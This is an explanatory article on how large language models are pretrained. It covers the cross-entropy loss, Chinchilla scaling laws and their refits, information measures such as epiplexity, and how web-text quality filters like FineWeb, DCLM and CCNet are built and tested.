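# Quantity and quality of training data: what AI systems count and what they do not measure

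## What a training objective counts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Before a developer can turn it into a chatbot or a coding agent, the model goes through pretraining, a long first stage in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many billions) until it predicts existing text well. That text is the training data, and most of it comes from the web, with books, news and computer code mixed in.

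Developers know exactly how much training text they have but much less about how good it is, because the field has no agreed way to measure quality. The standard loss that pretraining minimises has no variable for quality, and neither do the standard formulas that developers use to plan a training run.

### Tokens and the pretraining loss

Before text enters a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers count data in these tokens. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) gives an average of about 400 tokens per document in C4, a widely used collection of cleaned text from web pages. The count is exact for a given tokenizer, but another tokenizer will cut the same page differently and give a different number.

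During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 0.69, a probability of 1/16 gives 2.77, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The average surprisal per token is the pretraining loss (many papers call it cross-entropy), and lower is better. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a typical formula, an unweighted double sum over documents and the tokens in each document.

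A true statement, a false one and spam can all have the same loss. Examples are "Antibiotics kill bacteria" (true), "Antibiotics kill viruses" (false) and "Claim your prize" (spam), counting each word as one token for simplicity. If the model gives the first word of each passage a probability of 1/16, the second 1/4 and the third 1/2, the surprises are 2.77, 1.39 and 0.69. Each passage then has a loss of 1.62, the average of those surprises. The loss is calculated only from the probabilities, without checking whether the passage is true.

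If half of the training sentences that begin "Antibiotics kill" end in "bacteria" and half in "viruses", the loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of 1/2. If the false version is three times as common as the true one, the best probability for "viruses" rises to 3/4, and the false sentence has the lower loss, 1.48 against 1.85. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies this kind of imbalance in how often facts appear as a primary source of hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods.

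Real training doesn't follow the theory exactly, so trained models might still favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models, using 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would put 50% on the correct one. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters put 59.0% on it, and smaller models showed no preference. With errors that followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Models did somewhat favour the correct solution over a false rule of a different construction, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine.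 These problems are artificial, but the results roughly match what the arithmetic suggests, which is that training can discount random errors a little but mostly does not discount consistent ones.

Even if the training data contained no errors, a low loss would not mean that a model's statements were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to text, and shows that a model that does this well should still produce errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless as an estimate of what people write.

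The loss is still a useful measure of a *model*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes it as the company's primary way of tracking pretraining, measured on text held out of the training data. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, and strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell. Pachocki also says, in a passage reprinted in Mint's *Explained*, that the metric does not correspond directly to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers added that a low score does not prove accuracy. The loss is a sensible way to compare two models on the same text with the same tokenizer, but it is a poor guide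 to which of two texts is better, since repetitive boilerplate is easy to predict and a good proof may not be.

### The Chinchilla formula

More parameters and more tokens both lower the loss, and both cost compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results, a formula that predicts the loss from size and data:

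L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B scale those two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

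The formula is commonly named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their predictions. For those numbers, the size term is 0.0835 and the data term is 0.1632, so the predicted loss is 1.937. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4% on average (geometric mean). Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23, operations. Doubling the tokens lowers the data term to 0.1344 and the loss to 1.908, and raises the average probability to 14.8%, but it also doubles the compute.

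A slightly lower loss on the same data can go with large improvements in some of the things people value and none in others. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula gives it a loss of 1.993, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) with exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. The toxicity of text that the models produced without a prompt did not improve: the average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

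The constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. With the new constants, the worked example gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.957 for twice the tokens, so doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by 0.017, compared with 0.029 under the old constants.

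The problem extends beyond one faulty fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the training runs in a study keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size term and the data term shrink almost in step, so the fit can hardly distinguish A from B. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss at larger scale that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

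D is a count of tokens, so a trillion tokens of textbooks and a trillion tokens of spam enter the formula as the same value. Any effect of quality has to appear in the constants, which describe the particular dataset used for the fit. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted the same formula to 23 differently filtered or rewritten web datasets, and all five constants changed. But the constants are so loosely determined that they are a poor measure of quality. A lower E, for example, may mean only that the test text is easier to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data were good, but their formula has no term for quality. Later researchers, including Subramanyam and colleagues, have added one.

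### Where volume enters

Pretraining does not reward a model for volume, because the loss is an average. Duplicating the whole dataset leaves the same model's loss unchanged. If the loss were written as a total instead, adding text could only increase it. The model also does not choose its data. More varied text can help the model learn to predict better, which is the effect the data term describes.

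Developers decide the volume of training data when they plan a model. Before Chinchilla, most of the largest models had trained on around 300 billion tokens whatever their size. The prevailing advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues argued for increasing both in equal proportion, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often go far beyond it on purpose, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run afterwards. Reward training, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, differs in that the length of an answer can itself earn reward.

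Volume also matters within the dataset. Every token has the same weight, so a source with ten times the tokens has ten times the influence on training. Developers correct for this by hand when they choose how many epochs, or full passes, to make through each source. Chinchilla's training run of 1.4 trillion tokens covered Wikipedia 3.4 times, the main web collection 1.24 times, and only about an eighth of the available computer code. The decision to repeat Wikipedia more often is a kind of quality weight, set in the sampling plan rather than in the loss.

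### What people mean by quality

Much of the research on data quality starts from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation of the same name has collected since the late 2000s. The archive contains encyclopaedia entries and careful forum answers, but also menus, advertisements, near-duplicates and filler written for search engines. Researchers call a raw collection like this a pool, and a procedure that keeps some of its documents and discards the rest a quality filter. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, and the 23 datasets of Ardalani and colleagues all derive from it.

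Researchers have no settled definition of what such a filter should keep. Ardalani and colleagues call data quality "elusive and context-dependent" and mention topical diversity, grammar, leftover formatting, information density, factuality, fairness and safety. In older research on databases, summarised by Subramanyam and colleagues, the preferred criteria are accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity. In experiments on language models, "quality" usually has one of five meanings, and a text can do well on one and badly on another.

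The plainest meaning of quality is clean text, free of garbling, stray code and boilerplate. Subramanyam and colleagues use this meaning in their language-modelling experiments. They replace half the tokens in a fraction of the documents with random ones, so a dataset with a quarter of its documents damaged has a quality of 0.75. Factual correctness is a different kind of quality. For a second experiment, Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, which left the text clean and grammatical but false.

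Novelty is what a document adds to the rest of the data, so a second copy of a flawless article has none. Many automatic filters measure resemblance to a trusted source. A developer collects a reference set of text that seems good and trains a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into kinds, to tell it apart from the pool. The classifier then scores every page by its resemblance to the reference set, so a page that looks like an encyclopaedia entry may score well even if it is wrong.

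The remaining option is to measure benefit by training one model with the text and another without it, then comparing their performance. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is expensive, and the result is specific to the model size, budget and test used. When Ardalani and colleagues extrapolated their fitted curves, the curves crossed, so a dataset that performed better at small scale could perform worse at a larger one.

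Testing directly whether data benefits a model requires at least one training run, so filters normally rely on a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of that test. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A classifier's score may track usefulness fairly well across an unfiltered pool, but once a developer keeps only the top-scoring pages, the selection also favours features that raise the score without making a page more useful, such as a formal tone. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, even without bad intent. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of Chinchilla's language-modelling results might overstate its ability, because its training set was four times the size of Gopher's and so more likely to contain the test text.

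## Theory: measures of information and what they leave out

Besides the proxies behind quality filters, researchers can use general measures of data from information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes. These measures need no reference set or benchmark. The classical ones measure how much information a text contains. Epiplexity, which researchers proposed in January 2026, is meant to measure how much a model with limited computing power can learn from the text.

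### Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, defined the self-information of an outcome with probability P as log₂(1/P), measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1/16 therefore carries 4 bits. Self-information is the same as the surprisal used in the pretraining loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. Entropy is the average self-information over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. No code can transmit the outcomes in fewer bits than this on average.

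If a machine picks each character of a text at random from 26 letters and a space, each one has a probability of 1/27 and carries 4.75 bits, the most that an alphabet of this size allows. In "abababab", every character after the first carries 0 bits for a reader who knows the pattern. English falls in between, because an "e" is far more likely than an "x" after "th". By this measure, a page of random characters contains more information than a page of any book. But a model can learn nothing from the random page, because the earlier characters give no clue to the next one. The model's loss is at best 4.75 bits per character, whether it trains on a thousand random characters or a trillion.

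Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. A million repetitions of "ab" have a very short program, and so do the first million digits of pi. A random string needs a program about as long as itself, so random text again scores highest. Nearly all strings need a program about that long, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

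In 1988 Koppel proposed a measure called sophistication, which counts only the description of a string's pattern and leaves out the noise. Because it allows the program unlimited time, it is a poor guide to what a real computer can learn. For example, an encrypted file looks random to anyone without the key, even if a short program could produce it. Adding a time limit doesn't help, because a small, general-purpose interpreter with a timer can then serve as the "pattern" of every string, so every string gets the same low score.

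### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built the time limit into the definition in another way. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to data and finish within a time limit T. For each program P, they add its own length in bits, |P|, to the number of bits that the dataset X takes up when P's probabilities serve as the code. P* is the program with the smallest total:

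P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the dataset's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the part of the total that consists of patterns. The remaining term, the length of the encoded data, is the dataset's time-bounded entropy, the part that the best available program still can't predict.

Suppose a dataset takes up 10 million bits. A program that treats all characters as equally likely might be 1,000 bits long and leave the data at 10 million, for a total of 10.001 million. One that contains the common words might need 200,000 bits and shrink the data to 6 million, for a total of 6.2 million. One that stores whole passages might need 5 million bits and shrink the data to 4 million, for a total of 9 million. The program with the common words gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is its length, 200,000 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is the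 size of the data it compresses, 6 million bits.

If the time limit rises, a slower program that also handles grammar may be able to finish in time. If that program is 500,000 bits long and encoding the data with it takes another 3 million, its total of 3.5 million bits is the lowest, and the epiplexity of the same data rises from 200,000 to 500,000 bits. The epiplexity of a text therefore depends on how much computing time the observer has.

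The clearest case is the pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers use to stretch a short secret key into a long string that looks random. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount), the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but once it has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply.

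The mathematical guarantees that data can have high epiplexity are weak. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows very slowly and is far below what they estimate for natural data, so the claim that text is rich in structure depends on measurement.

### Two ways to estimate it

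Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the estimates use neural networks. The simpler method, prequential coding, needs only a loss curve, the record of a model's loss during training. A hypothetical sender encodes each batch of text with the current model, then trains the model on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch and trains an identical copy. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model, and the total length of the encoded batches equals the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate for the model alone, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

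Here are three invented loss curves, each for 5 million characters of training text. The middle columns give the average loss, in bits per character, for each successive million characters.

| Training text | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Final loss | Area above final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" repeated | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 million bits |
| Ordinary prose | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 million bits |
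| Random characters | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |

For the prose, the total area is 13.1 million bits. The final model would need 10 million bits for the same text, which leaves 3.1 million. The area for the random characters is larger, at 23.75 million bits, but all of it lies below the final loss. The repeated "ab" has a small area because the model learns the pattern almost immediately.

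This method is a heuristic because the final model gives only an upper limit on the smallest size to which the text can be compressed, and subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a reliable bound on what remains. Poor tuning can also distort the result, since a model that learns the same patterns more slowly has a larger area between its loss curve and the same final loss.

*Requential Coding*, by an overlapping group, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), describes a stricter method. A teacher model trains on the real data, and a student model trains on text that the teacher generates. Sender and receiver both have the student, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate texts from it. The sender transmits only the number of the candidate to train on, chosen so that the accepted texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The number of bits sent at each step is roughly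 the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far their predictions differ, and the estimate is the sum over all steps. For a coin that the teacher expects to land heads three times in four and the student half the time, the divergence is 0.19 bits per toss, while the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits. If the two models agree, the sender transmits almost nothing, however unpredictable the text.

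Sending a model this way would take too long to be practical, but calculating the length of the message takes only about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger. Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods mostly rank datasets alike, though this isn't guaranteed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter method's total never goes down, so it still includes things the student learned early and later forgot.

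### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues present epiplexity as a way out of three conflicts between classical information theory and the experience of training models.

Classical information theory does not account for the limited time an observer has for computation. In that theory, a deterministic procedure cannot add more information to its input than the length of the procedure itself. Yet DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from rules that take up a few hundred bytes. Models also improve when they train on synthetic text from other models. Both results make sense for an observer with limited time, who has the rules but cannot work out everything that follows from them.

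The group tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. Because the three programs are almost identical in length, the results are good evidence that computation can create something for a model to learn, but they do not show whether it is worth learning.

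The second conflict concerns order. In Shannon's theory, reading X and then Y gives the same total information as reading Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games recorded in two formats. When the moves come first, the model can find the final position simply by tracking them, but when the final position comes first, it has to work out how the game could have got there. The position-first format had higher entropy, meaning a worse loss, and also higher epiplexity, except at small budgets, where the two formats came out the same. Despite their higher loss, the position-first models were more useful after further training on 50,000 examples, matching the others at chess puzzles and doing clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

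The third conflict concerns the idea that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. A novelist may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the case. In one experiment, a short program generated sequences from a table of probabilities for eight symbols and gave the models only part of the table. The models learned to use that part and to infer the rest from the sequence, an inference the program itself does not make. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was hidden, and lower when all or none of it was.

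More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. When models had to predict the result of rule 54 after 64 steps, those with small compute budgets learned a growing collection of shortcuts about moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through intermediate steps did better, probably because it had found the simple rule, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data. If they are right, a larger model will usually find more to learn in the same text.

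### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with models of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, but in all three epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. The images had the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact shade of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues also ranked text above images, and ranked both far above random strings and endlessly repeating ones. These rankings fit the observation that pretraining on text has given models broader abilities than pretraining on images.

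For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined the loss-curve method with published scaling laws. With unlimited compute and a dataset of D tokens, the Chinchilla constants B and β give

S = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

Dividing by 0.693 converts the result from nats, the units of the natural logarithm, to bits. For a trillion tokens of language, the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. The constants for 32-by-32-pixel images give about 5 billion bits per trillion tokens. If a tokenizer first turns the images into codes for larger visual features, the figure rises to about 14 billion.

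The ranking is more believable than the amounts. The corrected Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published would lower the figure for language from 90 to 71 billion bits, still well above the figures for images. But the image figures nearly triple with a change of tokenizer. Each tokenizer's tokens cover a different amount of the image, so per-token comparisons between text and images partly reflect the choice of tokenizer.

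The group also used epiplexity to explain why some methods of choosing training data work. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an earlier method from Jiang and colleagues, shifts training towards the parts of a dataset where the loss is falling fastest. Jiang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources. Models trained with ADO did better on average over seven tasks than those trained with ordinary sampling, and they predicted the text of two other web collections better. Finzi and colleagues found that the data ADO chose also had higher epiplexity. ADO's design nearly guarantees this, since a fast-falling loss makes the area above the final loss large. The better task results are more informative, but they come from comparing only two ways of sampling.

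### Choosing and generating data by epiplexity

A direct test followed in August 2026, when Su, Potapczynski and colleagues used epiplexity to steer training (*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). The test was not independent, because two of the original authors took part.

Su and colleagues began by training a separate model, with 124 million parameters, on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on seven tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). The size of the models' weights, another simple summary of a trained model, showed almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.01). Five points are very few for a correlation, and they call the result suggestive.

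The selection method, EpiSelect, works on a dataset already divided into domains, such as patents or computer code. Every 1,000 training steps, it fits a scaling law to each domain's loss. The law includes the effect of training on other domains, since training on one kind of text can help with another. EpiSelect then estimates how much an extra token from each domain would add to the total epiplexity, and samples more from the domains with the largest expected gain. A small drop in loss late in training can add a lot to epiplexity. After a billion tokens, a further drop of 0.001 bits per token lowers the baseline under the whole loss curve, which adds a million bits to the area between the baseline and the curve.

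The Pile was a poor test of such methods. Its largest domain, general web text, holds 41% of the tokens, and a model trained on that domain alone beat ADO. Su and colleagues therefore moved to a balanced version of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained each model on about 15.7 billion tokens, repeated every run with three random seeds, and averaged accuracy over ten tasks. With 124 million parameters, sampling by domain size scored 38.7%, ADO 39.4% and EpiSelect 39.5%, so ADO and EpiSelect were level. With 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 42.2%, 42.8% and 43.3%, in the same order. EpiSelect's half-point lead over ADO at the larger size is small but exceeds the variation between seeds, which was 0.1 to 0.2 points. Two model sizes are not enough to show that the lead grows with scale.

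EpiGen, the companion method, generates new text. It starts with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one as the generator and the other as the learner. In each of 6,000 rounds, the generator writes 32 passages and the learner trains on them for ten steps. The generator's reward is how much the learner's loss falls after this training, measured on the new passages together with a sample of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to produce passages that received an above-average reward. Both noise and text that is already predictable receive little reward.

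Su and colleagues compared EpiGen with an unchanged GPT-2 as generator and with two other rewards, one for predictable text and one for the fall in loss on only the newest passages. They measured perplexity, an exponential form of the loss that is lower for more predictable text, and the share of four-token sequences that repeat within a passage. They also fine-tuned every learner on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

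| Source of extra training text | Learner's perplexity on real web text | GPT-2's perplexity on the generated text | Repeated sequences | Learner's GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.7 | – | – | 73.9 ± 1.6 |
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 26.6 | 63.1 | 1.6% | 76.0 ± 0.2 |
| EpiGen | 27.4 | 58.2 | 0.7% | 76.7 ± 0.3 |
| Reward for predictable text | 32.9 | 5.8 | 46.8% | 75.9 ± 0.3 |
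| Reward on newest passages only | 29.0 | 169.7 | 0.2% | 76.3 ± 0.4 |

For comparison, real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 under GPT-2, with 3.4% repeated sequences. The other two rewards failed, one by pushing the text towards repetition and the other by pushing it towards noise. EpiGen's text stayed much closer to ordinary writing, so the theory did well on this measure.

The GLUE scores are weaker evidence. Training on EpiGen's text raised scores by 2.8 points over the original model, but text from an unchanged GPT-2 raised them by 2.1. Even text from the generator that repeated nearly half its sequences raised them by 2.0, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes good synthetic text from bad. All the synthetic text also made the learners worse at predicting real text, and EpiGen's text made them slightly worse than the unchanged GPT-2's did. Mixtures with 50% or 75% real text gave better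 GLUE scores than real or synthetic text alone.

### Relevance, truth and harm

Of the usual meanings of data quality, epiplexity is closest to novelty. A second copy of an article adds almost nothing to the shortest program, and random garbling counts as entropy, not epiplexity. But epiplexity doesn't measure what the learned structure is about. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn a great deal from high-epiplexity data that has no bearing on a particular task. Chess records ranked above images, but someone building a system to read X-rays would still want the images. The same problem affects the five-domain correlation. Scientific papers and computer code had the lowest epiplexity, but the tasks mostly tested general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Training on code might well have produced the best results on a test of programming ability.

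The definition doesn't depend on truth either. If someone swaps "France" and "Japan" throughout an encyclopaedia, a very short program can undo the swap. By one of the basic properties that Finzi and colleagues prove, the shortest total description of the false version is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the true one, provided the little extra time needed for the swap is allowed. There is no reason to expect much difference in epiplexity. Random mistakes, by contrast, count as entropy because a model cannot predict them. Krestnikov found a similar difference between random and consistent errors in small models.

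EpiGen's output has this weakness too. Its reward depends only on how the learner's loss changes, not on whether the text is true. The samples that Su and colleagues print include a garbled news report about a finance minister's statement to Parliament, and they note that such text may be "factually hallucinated". Epiplexity also does not separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. A chemistry manual could have the same epiplexity whether it explained how to make medicines or poisons.

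## Controlled comparisons: how quality filters are built and what they gain

Epiplexity is still an experimental tool. Developers who prepare web text as training data use a method that takes less computation. They extract the text of each page, discard pages that break simple rules, remove copies, score the remaining pages and keep the highest-scoring ones.

### The standard experiment

To test whether a step in this routine helps, developers train two models with the same architecture, parameter count and number of training tokens, so that only the data differ. They then compare the models' benchmark scores, because training loss is a poor guide to which text is better.

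Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this method to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token public dataset from the AI company Hugging Face. They tested filters by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, and used 350 billion tokens for the larger confirming runs. They trained two models per version of the data, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores. They picked benchmarks on which models this small score above chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. In total, they trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s.

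Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM for short), turned the same design into a public competition. Entrants select data from a shared pool of Common Crawl text, 240 trillion tokens in all, and train with a fixed recipe at one of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens up to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. The main score averages 22 tasks. Each task's accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

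score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 40% on four-option questions therefore scores 20. Li and colleagues tested ten curation methods at several scales. The correlation with results at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters and 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. This is good evidence that small trials can guide somewhat larger ones, but all of these runs are small compared with those for released models. Penedo and colleagues' 350-billion-token runs each took about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/160 of what training Chinchilla took.

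### From web archive to clean text

The first step is to extract the text from web pages, and the choice of extractor affects how well the trained model scores. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of every page, but it retains a lot of menus and boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues instead extracted the text from the original HTML with a program called trafilatura. In Li and colleagues' test with 1.4 billion parameters, the ready-made text gave a DCLM score of 20.7 and trafilatura gave 24.5. Another extractor, resiliparse, gave 24.1 and ran eight times as fast as trafilatura.

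Penedo and colleagues then removed adult sites with a blocklist and kept pages that a language identifier scored at least 0.65 for English. Next they applied rules that DeepMind had written for Gopher's training data. These rules limit word count and repetition, and require stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of" that appear in nearly all ordinary prose but may be missing from a list of keywords. About 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web remained.

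Rules of this kind need adapting to each language. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) built a German pipeline with German stop words and different limits on word length. They ran the steps that needed the least computation first, so that later steps had less text to process. The pipeline reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion. They also trained a model on pages that the document rules had rejected. It did worse than every model trained on accepted pages, but its scores still rose during training, so a model can learn something even from poor text.

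Deduplication was the step that most surprised Penedo and colleagues. They used MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and defines the similarity s of two documents by the runs they share. A MinHash is a number computed in such a way that two documents get the same value with probability s. The FineWeb pipeline computes 112 of them per document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in any group. The probability of that is

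1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which comes to 5% for documents that are 50% similar, 77% at 75% similarity and over 99.9% at 90%.

Deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, starting with the newest, left only 4 trillion tokens, and the resulting models were hardly better than before. To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the 31 billion tokens kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text removed from it. The removed text produced the better model, and the kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, so removing everything that reappears from an old snapshot leaves mostly pages that nobody maintained or copied. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models.

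Penedo and colleagues used the failed version of the 2013 snapshot to find new filtering rules. They compared it with the better version on over 50 statistics, turned the differences into 16 candidate rules, and tested each by training models. They kept three rules, which discard pages on which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Filtering with these rules and some older ones from C4 produced the final 15 trillion tokens.

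### Perplexity under a model of trusted text

Rules can remove garbage, but they can't rank the pages that remain. Filtering those pages by quality requires a score and a cut-off. One early method was to train a small language model on text that people trust and score each page by how well the model predicts it. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) did this for 48 languages, using simple models trained on Wikipedia that predict each word or word part from the previous four. It sorted each language's pages by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a page better, and divided them into three equal parts called head, middle and tail.

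News articles and other carefully written text mostly ended up in the head. When Wenzek and colleagues trained English word representations on each part and tested them on analogies, accuracy fell from 77.9% for the head to 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. But the tail also contained valid text, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, which landed there because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. The researchers therefore published the scores without deleting any text.

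### Classifiers and their reference sets

OpenAI's GPT-3 made the classifier the usual alternative. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, OpenAI's classifier gave every Common Crawl page a score s between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to a reference set. This set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Because a fixed cut-off would have kept only pages that resemble the reference set, OpenAI chose pages partly at random. It kept a page if a random number from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 was larger than 1 − s. The probability of keeping a page is then (2 − s)^−9, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0.

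The strictness of such a rule depends on α, which developers have set for reasons that have little to do with quality. *The Pile* (2021) used α = 3 because it yielded the amount of text needed. With the paper's classifier, that setting kept 24% of pages, while OpenAI's setting would have kept 6%. A fair test of strictness has to hold the quantity of text constant. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) did so by building 40-gigabyte training sets with six values of α. The stricter settings needed more raw text to reach that size.

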